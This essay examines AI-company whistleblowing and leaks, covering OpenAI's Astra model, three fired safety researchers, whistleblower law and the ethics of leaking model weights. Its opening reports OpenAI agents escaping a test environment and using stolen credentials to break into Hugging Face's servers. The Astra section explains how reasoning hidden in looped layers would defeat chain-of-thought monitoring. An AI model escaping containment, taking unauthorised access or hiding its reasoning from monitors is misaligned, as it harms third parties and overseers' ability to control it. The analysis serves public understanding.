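Coxon got far more attention than most leakers do, but he gave Congress little to investigate. A less famous disclosure about OpenAI gave Congress more to investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a testing environment. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to get information they needed for a task.

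The *New York Times* later reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats repeated this account in a letter to Altman. They pointed out that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The story included a specific decision, its timing and the reason for it, so the lawmakers could ask OpenAI why it had omitted the warnings, but it didn't reveal how to build OpenAI's models.

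### The report on how OpenAI built Astra

On September 1, 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used a technique called "recurrent depth" in part of Astra, a model it was about to release. The technique makes a model cheaper to run but leaves less of its reasoning for people to read. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, explains why this alarmed safety experts.

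A language model does its calculations in layers, each with its own weights. In an ordinary model, the numbers pass through every layer once to produce one word or piece of a word. To solve a hard problem, the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and uses them as input for what it writes next. In a model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, the numbers pass through some of the layers several times before each word. This adds calculation between one word and the next that never appears as text.

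An invented example shows how this can save money. Suppose a model has 80 layers and needs 1,000 words of written reasoning to solve a problem, which takes 80,000 passes through a layer. Running 20 of those layers three times instead of once raises the count to 120 passes per word, but if the model then needs only 500 words, the total falls to 60,000. The company uses a quarter less computing, and anyone monitoring the model has half as much written reasoning to read. OpenAI had not published the real figures.

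Companies read chains of thought to catch agents that are misbehaving. This written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model is doing, but Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading it was one of the only ways investigators had been able to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. If an agent had planned the attack inside its looped layers, the investigators would instead have had long lists of numbers that nobody can yet reliably interpret.

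Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He and several colleagues criticised *The Information* for causing undue alarm, and said they had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to this kind of design. He promised to share more about how Astra worked.

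Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later fired, had investigated why the chains of thought of Astra-class models became somewhat harder to monitor. He has not said publicly what the cause was, so this doesn't prove that recurrent depth was responsible.

Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its technique. OpenAI might use it sparingly, but rivals who saw it working in a leading model could go further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

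This disclosure exposed a decision that people outside OpenAI had good reason to care about, especially since Pachocki had helped write a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how easily people could monitor their models. It also gave rivals an algorithmic insight, though only in outline. They learned that OpenAI trusted looped transformers enough to use them in its best model, but researchers had been publishing papers on the idea for years.

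Only a few companies can use this information, but they are the ones the safety experts were worried about, and the leak can't be undone. It probably saved them weeks or months rather than years, since Pachocki had promised details and outsiders could study the model after its release. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) described researchers already debating how much of Astra's reasoning was missing from its visible text.

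The source could have told most of this story without naming the technique. Saying "OpenAI's next model does part of its reasoning in a form people can't read" would have been enough for readers to understand the safety problem and for reporters to question Pachocki. Specialists might have guessed the method but would not have been sure. Naming it helped experts judge how serious the change was and may have made the story harder to deny, but those benefits seem modest compared with telling every rival lab what to try.

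Another, more official route was the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, under which a company reports to the EU's AI Office on how well people can monitor its models. A regulator can ask about the technique without revealing it to rival labs, although the public may never see the answer.

The source may have been an employee who feared the technique, an employee who was proud of it, or someone who talked too much. The article can't count as a principled insider's disclosure unless the source's motives become known.

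### The three researchers OpenAI fired

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition that used the idea.

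A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied being the source of the Astra article and wrote that they did not know who was. They said they had no reason to leak the story, because it "undermined our own work on cross-company limits" on models that nobody can monitor. They did not explain how, but a likely reason is that each company will accept such a limit only if it expects the others to keep to it, and the article suggested that OpenAI had already gone ahead.

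The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI had dismissed them. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, both safety organisations, to investigate the attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR. He said a manager cited how he had communicated with METR as the reason, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

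Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply that he had leaked the company's technology. He denied it, and according to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Wang said that OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

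OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that their dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI did not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. The company has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

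According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

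Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking, because many people use them simply for privacy. The messages also make the dispute harder to resolve, since neither the researchers nor OpenAI can produce them once they are deleted.

If OpenAI's suspicion is right, it had a real grievance. Companies will let in fewer outside evaluators if they can't control what those evaluators see. The harm would still have been much smaller than if the same designs had gone to a rival, since Redwood Research does not build frontier models. However, a safety researcher can repeat what he hears, and the designs would be useful to anyone who does build such models.

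It is also hard to be confident that OpenAI was retaliating. The three wrote that, until the firings, employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Hundreds of their colleagues had signed the petition, so if OpenAI wanted to silence critics, it could have fired many others. But OpenAI gave each of the three a different explanation, apparently put none of them in writing, and has made only general accusations in public, so nobody outside the company can tell which side is right.

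The firings could still discourage people who did nothing wrong. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Even if she is mistaken about OpenAI's motives, an employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke can't be sure of following it. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would also help the company, which could then enforce them without looking vindictive.

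OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher. He had written a memo criticising the company's protection against theft and shared it with the board after a security incident. OpenAI said he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said everything in the material was already public. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises his account but cautions that it is only one side of the story.

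In their October 29 letter, the 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and urged Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. According to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers wanted the pause to continue until independent oversight was in place. They gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions.

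The work that the three say they were doing could make some leaks unnecessary. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal records and then published a report on the attack, so the public learned what had gone wrong without seeing the records. The *Sunday Times* had also relied on experts to check Mordechai Vanunu's photographs, but OpenAI itself chose METR and Redwood and could end their access at any time. In September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access, and OpenAI said after the firings that it would keep that promise.

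### Thirty whistleblowers from other fields

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), Ethan Beri of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of RAND studied older cases to see what AI companies' employees might do. They took a random sample of 30 from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. Beri spent about two hours on each, using interviews and news articles to answer questions about the person, the wrongdoing and the motive.

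At least 26 of the 30 seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, but few had purely moral motives. At least ten also had a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. Mixed motives fit the leakers of earlier decades better than a division into idealists and traitors does. This pattern suggests that a company shouldn't dismiss a complaint because the person making it is angry.

Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their organisation, but at least 25 eventually told someone outside it. Their employers or others retaliated against 17 to 20 of them. The number is a range because Beri and Baker could not find enough information about some cases. Only four tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later identified.

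Beri and Baker acknowledge weaknesses in their method. They studied only people whose disclosures had some success, so they could not compare them with people who were ignored or decided to keep quiet. The lists also favour famous people, which probably explains why so few were anonymous. With a sample of only 30, the share of all whistleblowers with a moral motive could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent, even if the lists were representative.

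A list of notable whistleblowers also can't show whether insiders prefer to expose conduct or hand over technology, because it is made up of people who reported wrongdoing and so contains mostly disclosures of conduct. Klaus Fuchs was an insider who acted on principle, but he would not normally appear on such a list because people call him a spy. The list can show what happens to people who disclose conduct, but not how many others chose differently.

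### Anonymous disclosures about AI companies

In *Anonymous Sources*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps AI employees find legal and other advice, reports that it tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which related to AI safety. It says that anonymous disclosures in that year outnumbered all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade.

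AIWI does not explain how it selected the 30, so the comparison can't show how quickly anonymous reporting is growing. Journalists also write far more about AI than they did a decade ago. The definition of a case is also loose. In at least four of the 16 published cases, many or all of the sources worked outside AI companies, for instance in the Pentagon or elsewhere in the federal government.

The list still shows what the sources revealed. An anonymous Meta employee, for example, gave Reuters a 200-page policy document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and changed it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for sexual images of children, some of which the company's Grok model had fulfilled. Meta engineers told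 the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was not ready for release.

None of the 16 cases gave readers a way to build or run a company's model. Even the engineers who talked about Behemoth, an unreleased model, needed only to describe its problems. Several disclosures had quick effects, although AIWI sometimes gives a leak more credit than the evidence supports. For example, French police raided xAI's offices days after a critical article appeared, but a raid usually takes longer than that to prepare.

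Staying anonymous is becoming harder. In February 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, email and documents. The team gave it a news article, and it searched for matching material and the employees who could have seen it. An employee can reduce this risk by telling a reporter only things that many colleagues know, but that rules out many of the specific facts that make a disclosure easy to check.

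### What public cases cannot show

An employee who exposes misconduct usually wants as many people as possible to know about it, but both parties to a secret transfer of technology want to hide it. The company that owns the technology may never notice, or may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. Lists of public cases will therefore include most successful conduct disclosures and miss most successful secret transfers, as they would have missed Theodore Hall's for half a century.

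The absence of publicly known cases may be only weak evidence that no insider has leaked a frontier lab's weights. If insiders had secretly passed weights to somebody 20 times, and each transfer had a one in twenty chance of becoming public by now, the chance that none had become public would be about 36 percent (0.95^20). With 100 transfers, it would be less than 1 percent. But nobody knows the chance of discovery, and if it is much lower than one in twenty, even many thefts could have stayed hidden.

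Transfers become public only when they go wrong. Shortly before OpenAI fired the three researchers, police arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. The public knows about that allegation only because of the arrest.

Public uploads are different because people would notice them. Users identified both LLaMA and Miqu within days. If an employee had put a frontier lab's latest weights online between 2024 and 2026, the world would almost certainly know. Thousands of people work at these companies and many of them disagree strongly with their employers, so the absence of any known case is significant, though it may partly be because employees could not get the files past the company's security.

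It also reflects what most of them are worried about. Coxon, Kokotajlo and the three researchers all think that AI companies are moving too fast or watching their models too little. Giving the models to everyone would make both problems worse. An employee who mainly objects to one company controlling such a powerful technology would have more reason to release it, but nobody with that objection appears among AIWI's 16 cases.

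## What the law protects

Under American law, the treatment of a leak depends mostly on who received it and what the leaker knew or intended, and only indirectly on whether it exposed conduct or handed over protected technology. An AI employee who reports a danger to the right official may have real protection, while a colleague who gives the same facts to a newspaper has almost none. European law addresses the distinction more directly, because it protects people only for revealing what they had good reason to think was necessary to expose a breach.

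### State secrets

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to wilfully give information "relating to the national defense" to anyone not entitled to receive it. If the leaker shared the information in conversation rather than in documents, prosecutors must also prove that she had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison, and a separate section sets much heavier penalties for delivering such information to a foreign government.

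In 1941 the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly, to include the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness". That definition can cover a history of decisions about a war as easily as it covers a weapon. Prosecutors used the Espionage Act against both Daniel Ellsberg, whose leaked papers didn't explain how to build anything, and Joshua Schulte, who took the CIA's hacking tools.

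The Act has no public-interest defence. The judge at Ellsberg's trial would not let him tell the jury why he had copied the papers, and later judges have kept similar explanations from juries. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst who had sent secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British defence magazine. Morison argued that Congress had aimed the Act at spies, but the court found that its wording did not exempt leaks to the press. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects an official who leaks evidence of government wrongdoing.

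It isn't clear whether the Act could apply to an employee of an AI company. Its wording is not limited to government staff, but courts have generally applied it only to information the government itself was keeping secret. A model a lab trained with its own money doesn't obviously qualify, though one it adapted for the Pentagon might. Congress has not created an AI equivalent of Restricted Data, the category that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the start.

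The Tshwane Principles are much closer to the distinction between conduct and capability. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres published them in June 2013, a week after the first Snowden story. The principles allow governments to withhold information about the production and capabilities of weapons. They also list kinds of wrongdoing that officials and contractors should be free to disclose, including crimes, human rights violations, corruption, dangers to public health and safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of these.

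An official who goes to the public should have protection if reporting internally has failed or would be dangerous, or if lives are at immediate risk. She must also have revealed only as much as was reasonably necessary and reasonably believed that the benefit to the public outweighed the harm. If a government punishes leaks as crimes, the drafters thought it should do so only for narrow categories of information, such as technical data about nuclear weapons.

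Under one passage in the principles, the public must be able to know that a state possesses nuclear weapons, but not necessarily the details of how it makes them. By this standard, Mordechai Vanunu was right to reveal Israel's arsenal but had less justification for revealing the production details. However, the principles do not bind any court. They also cover people who work for governments, so most employees of AI companies could not rely on them even if Congress adopted them in full.

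### Company secrets

A private company that wants to punish a leak will usually turn to trade secret law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and training methods easily fit this definition. The existence of a withheld model might fit too, at least until someone at the company mentions it publicly.

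The owner of a trade secret can sue a person who discloses it, but prosecutors have to prove more to convict that person of theft. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires that the person intend to convert the secret "to the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner", and know or intend that this will injure the owner. Congress probably wasn't thinking about principled leakers, but the requirement partly separates the two kinds of leak, because an employee who tells a reporter that her company hid a test result isn't trying to give anyone the commercial use of a secret.

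Someone who posts a model's weights knows that businesses will run the model without paying for it, and uploading is one of the acts the statute lists. She could argue that she wanted to break a monopoly and did not care who made money. No court has decided whether that would be a defence.

In 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act added an immunity for whistleblowers, section 1833(b). A person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". According to the U.S. Code, she may also put the secret in a court filing under seal, and contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees when they sue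 an employee whose agreement omits it.

The immunity depends on who receives the secret and why, not on the kind of secret, so in principle an employee could give an official the weights themselves. But she would have trouble explaining why reporting a crime required handing over the whole model, and the immunity doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get it. The official must be federal, state or local, which seems to exclude the European Union's AI Office and the British government's AISI. The immunity covers claims under trade secret law, so a company might still try to sue her for breaking her contract.

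### What happened to Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began taking confidential files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that a jury convicted him in January 2026 after three hours of deliberation. Seven counts were for trade secret theft and seven for economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

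Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on August 20. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", he wrote, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

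The theft convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each count carried up to ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese organisations (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

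Schulte got 40 years, most of it for leaking the CIA's technology, while Ding got less than a year for stealing Google's. The cases differed in other ways, since Schulte's material reached the public and the CIA lost its tools, but the law punishes crimes involving state secrets far more severely than those involving company secrets, even when both kinds of secret give the recipient a capability.

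An idealist who leaks model weights could be punished more harshly than Ding was. The penalty in such a case depends partly on the value of what the thief took, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, published before the sentencing. A judge could value a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. An employee who sent the weights to a foreign government because she distrusted her own would also have the intent that Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had and that prosecutors failed to prove in Ding's case.

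### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 includes protections specifically for AI whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Three months earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which he had commissioned from experts, recommended clear whistleblower protections. The law took effect in January 2026 and forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report certain dangers.

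The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that this is narrower than the definition in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. A safety researcher would qualify, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, might not have.

Such an employee may report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not list newspapers or private safety organisations. OpenAI accused three researchers of sharing confidential information with one such organisation.

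SB 53 can apply to a model that no customer has used. Large developers must regularly send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks. An employee who knows that her company left an alarming result about a withheld model out of its summary could therefore report a violation of the law as well as a danger.

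### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate sent it to a committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. The proposal had not become law when they wrote in August.

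The bill is broader than SB 53 in most respects. The U.S. Senate text covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act. An employee who won a retaliation case would get her job back with double back pay, and the company could not make her sign these rights away.

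The bill also protects a person who reports poor security that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. It would protect an employee who warned a senator that her company guarded its weights badly, but not one who posted the weights to prove it. The bill protects only a "lawful act."

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but find several gaps. A company could defend itself by calling almost any response it had made to the danger appropriate. Researchers at outside testing organisations might have no protection against the lab whose model they had tested. The remedies do not mention equity, which matters a great deal in this industry. According to the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise it.

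Neither SB 53 nor the bill protects someone who goes to the press. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, think some such limit is sensible because an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. That is a good reason not to protect someone who publishes a training method, but a poor reason to deny protection to someone who tells a reporter only that a test went badly. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when official reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

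Congress might also weaken existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years. The proposal's effect on SB 53's whistleblower rules would depend on its final wording.

### The European rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, shareholders and the staff of contractors, so it probably reaches more outside evaluators than the American bill does. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. They may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The EU's AI Office opened a secure tool for such reports in November 2025.

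Unlike SB 53 and the American bill, the directive also protects some people who go public. A whistleblower may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She may do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because it could do irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would probably expose her to retaliation or achieve nothing, perhaps because the company could destroy the evidence.

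If she meets these conditions, her disclosure is lawful even when it contains trade secrets. But she must have had reasonable grounds to think that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive also doesn't excuse her if she committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get it. Disclosing an email that shows managers lied to the AI Office would usually meet the necessity requirement. It's hard to think of a breach that somebody could reveal only by posting the weights.

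The directive protects most frontier lab employees less than this suggests. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European law will rarely help her if an American employer then fires her. The AI Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to models that companies use only internally.

### Four acts compared

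The table applies these rules to an employee of an American lab, except in the last row, where she works in the EU. "Undecided" marks a question that no court appears to have settled.

| | Telling a regulator about a withheld model | Telling a newspaper about it | Publishing its training method | Posting its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Espionage Act** | Very unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply to a company's own model (undecided) | Might apply to work done for the military (undecided) | Might apply to a model the military uses (undecided) |
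| **US trade secret law** | Immune if she reports a suspected violation in confidence; if the danger is lawful, undecided | The company could sue if the model's existence is a trade secret (undecided); a crime is unlikely | The company can sue; a crime if she means others to profit, undecided if she doesn't | The company can sue; a crime if she means others to profit, undecided if she doesn't |
| **SB 53** | Protected if she works on safety risks and reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
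| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill)** | Would protect her if she reports a federal violation or a neglected danger | Would not protect her | Would not protect her | Would not protect her |
| **EU directive and AI Act** | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach; undecided for a model used only internally | Protected if she suspects a breach and meets the conditions for going public | Protected only if necessary to reveal a breach, which would be rare (undecided) | Almost certainly not protected (undecided) |

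Neither SB 53 nor the American bill protects an employee for telling a newspaper that a model exists or for posting its weights, though the two disclosures have very different effects. She is still much less likely to go to prison for talking to the newspaper. But if she expects to lose her job either way, she has less legal reason than she should to choose the smaller disclosure.

### When a danger breaks no law

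Many whistleblower laws apply only to reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI employees is legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that finds in a routine test that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think users can easily get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. When they wrote in June 2025, it was doubtful that an employee who confidentially told the government about this would have had any remedy if the company fired her.

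SB 53 has since narrowed the gap in California, because lying about a catastrophic risk now breaks the law, but its threshold for catastrophic risk still excludes a lot. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, nobody reported any deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An employee who had warned officials beforehand would have had to argue that she reasonably feared something far worse. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. They say most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York as the exception.

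The laws also leave a gap in protection. SB 53 protects an employee who reports a lawful but catastrophic danger, but the federal trade secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If her report contained a trade secret, her company could not fire her for reporting but might try to sue her for disclosing the secret. The federal bill could have a similar problem, since a company could argue that revealing a trade secret about a lawful danger was not a "lawful act". A careful employee can avoid most of this legal risk by leaving out the technical details.

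Employees who think their company is being reckless have at least one official they can safely tell, but none of these laws helps an employee who thinks her company is becoming too powerful by keeping a powerful model for itself. The withholding is legal, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would cover her complaint unless the model is dangerous even in the company's own hands. She could write to a member of Congress without naming any secrets, but if the company fired her for it, she would probably have no claim under either.

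## Whether handing over the technology can be justified

An employee who thinks her company is gaining too much power by keeping a strong model to itself has the best moral argument for handing over technology, though the law helps her least. If the wrong is that only one company has the model, telling people about it may not change that, but giving them the model might. The main writers on the ethics of leaking wrote mostly about government secrets rather than cases like hers. Their conditions exclude nearly every handover of technology, though two of the writers leave room for one in extreme cases.

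### What the insider must be exposing

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, the philosopher Bok (1980) described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from inside their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. In her 1982 book *Secrets*, which Kirkus Reviews quotes, she wrote that secrecy "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice". She did not think it was wrong in itself.

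An alarm tells people about a danger so that they can respond. Someone who uploads a model's weights may also get people's attention, but it is her announcement that alerts them, and the file only adds to the danger. Bok's description therefore fits disclosing conduct but not releasing a capability.

Later writers disagree about how bad the hidden conduct has to be to justify a leak. The political theorist Sagar (2015) sets the strictest test in *Against Moral Absolutism*. He would allow a leak only on clear and convincing evidence that officials have broken the law, and he thinks an employee who objects to a lawful policy on grounds of conscience should resign. In *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, the Harvard law professor Benkler (2014) proposed a court defence for leakers that would also cover "systemic error, incompetence, or malfeasance"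 that breaks no law. Congress has not adopted it, and *The Public Interest Defense*, an article from a Northwestern University law journal, calls such reform a long shot.

The philosopher Delmas (2015) argues in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that if a government hides a programme that citizens ought to know about and debate, the concealment alone can justify a leak, even if the programme is legal.

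Keeping a model secret is usually legal, so an employee could not justify even telling a journalist about it under Sagar's test. She often could under Delmas's test, and perhaps under Benkler's. Benkler would have protected Perry Fellwock, who revealed the NSA's existence in a magazine interview in the early 1970s. Part of Benkler's reason, that nobody can oversee an agency they have never heard of, applies equally to a secret model.

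A company also has a weaker claim to secrecy than a democratic government does. Delmas thinks leaking a democracy's secrets is presumptively wrong because citizens have decided together who holds which powers, and the leaker overrides that decision. Citizens never voted to let a lab keep its model secret, though they didn't vote to let an employee distribute it either.

### Last resort and minimal disclosure

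Most of these writers want the insider to try something milder first. Sagar asks for the "least drastic means", and a review of his 2013 book on leaks in Inside Story gives the example of complaining internally before going to the legislature or the press. In *Just and Unjust Leaks*, the political philosopher Walzer says that leakers can claim civil disobedience only if they first tried to convince a superior. Delmas would not require lawful attempts that would be useless. She cites Thomas Drake, an NSA official who complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and both congressional intelligence committees. The government later prosecuted him. Benkler's defence does not require the leaker to try milder steps first.

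If an insider should try milder steps before talking to a newspaper, she should presumably try the newspaper before posting the weights.

The requirement to disclose as little as possible is even harder for a capability disclosure to meet. Sagar calls the leaker's warrant "tenuous" because leakers act for fellow citizens who never authorised them, and concludes that they must act modestly. Benkler says a leaker can limit the damage by leaving out unrelated documents, blacking out details, waiting until the danger has passed or choosing a newsroom with experience of sensitive files. He writes that dumping everything online "would offer no meaningful mitigation", and he sees no reason to protect a secret leak to a foreign government.

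Walzer says a leaker must give documents only to people whose later behaviour she can be reasonably confident about, and he criticises Snowden on this ground for sharing information with the *South China Morning Post*. By that standard, uploading a model's weights publicly is about the worst choice a leaker could make, because anyone can download them. She also can't black out the dangerous parts of the weights, as an editor can with a document.

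Benkler might still protect someone whose disclosure both exposed wrongdoing and revealed technology if, like Vanunu, she could not prove what she knew without technical evidence, because he would let a very serious wrong make up for weak precautions. He would also make the government prove that the harm was specific and imminent as well as substantial. That rule works well for embarrassing diplomatic cables but badly for model weights, which could do enormous harm even if no one could say in advance when or to whom.

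People can agree on the conditions and still disagree about whether a case meets them. Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of Sagar's book, thought Snowden had met most if not all of Sagar's conditions. In a June 2015 essay, Sagar himself concluded that Snowden had not, because all three branches of government had approved the surveillance programs. A month earlier, the Second Circuit had ruled that the phone records program was unlawful. If a specialist and a federal court can differ about whether officials broke the law, an employee deciding alone can easily get it wrong.

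Only Delmas and Walzer leave room for extreme cases. Delmas says the duty to respect a government's secrets depends on the government's legitimacy, and that people living under a tyranny have a right, perhaps even a duty, to interfere with how it distributes power. Walzer compares a monstrous government operation to a massacre, which anyone who can stop it should stop, "regardless of the costs imposed on the killers". An insider might use either argument to defend releasing a technology. But Walzer disregards only harm to the killers, and releasing a dangerous model would mostly harm people who had done nothing wrong.

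These writers were all asking when whistleblowing is justified, so it isn't surprising that they mostly exclude the release of technology. But an act that isn't whistleblowing may still be justified, such as breaking down a door to rescue a prisoner.

### The case for the distinction

Exposing an institution's conduct lets other people decide what to do about it. If the public learns that a lab has a secret model, a legislature can order outside inspections, force the company to sell access, forbid it to use the model or do nothing. Once the weights are online, most of those choices are gone, because the government can still regulate the company but anyone can download the model.

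Walzer thinks that only fellow citizens can judge a leak, and only afterwards. If they decide that the leaker was wrong to expose a policy, they can still keep the policy, whereas if they decide that she was wrong to release model weights, they can punish her but can't get the weights back.

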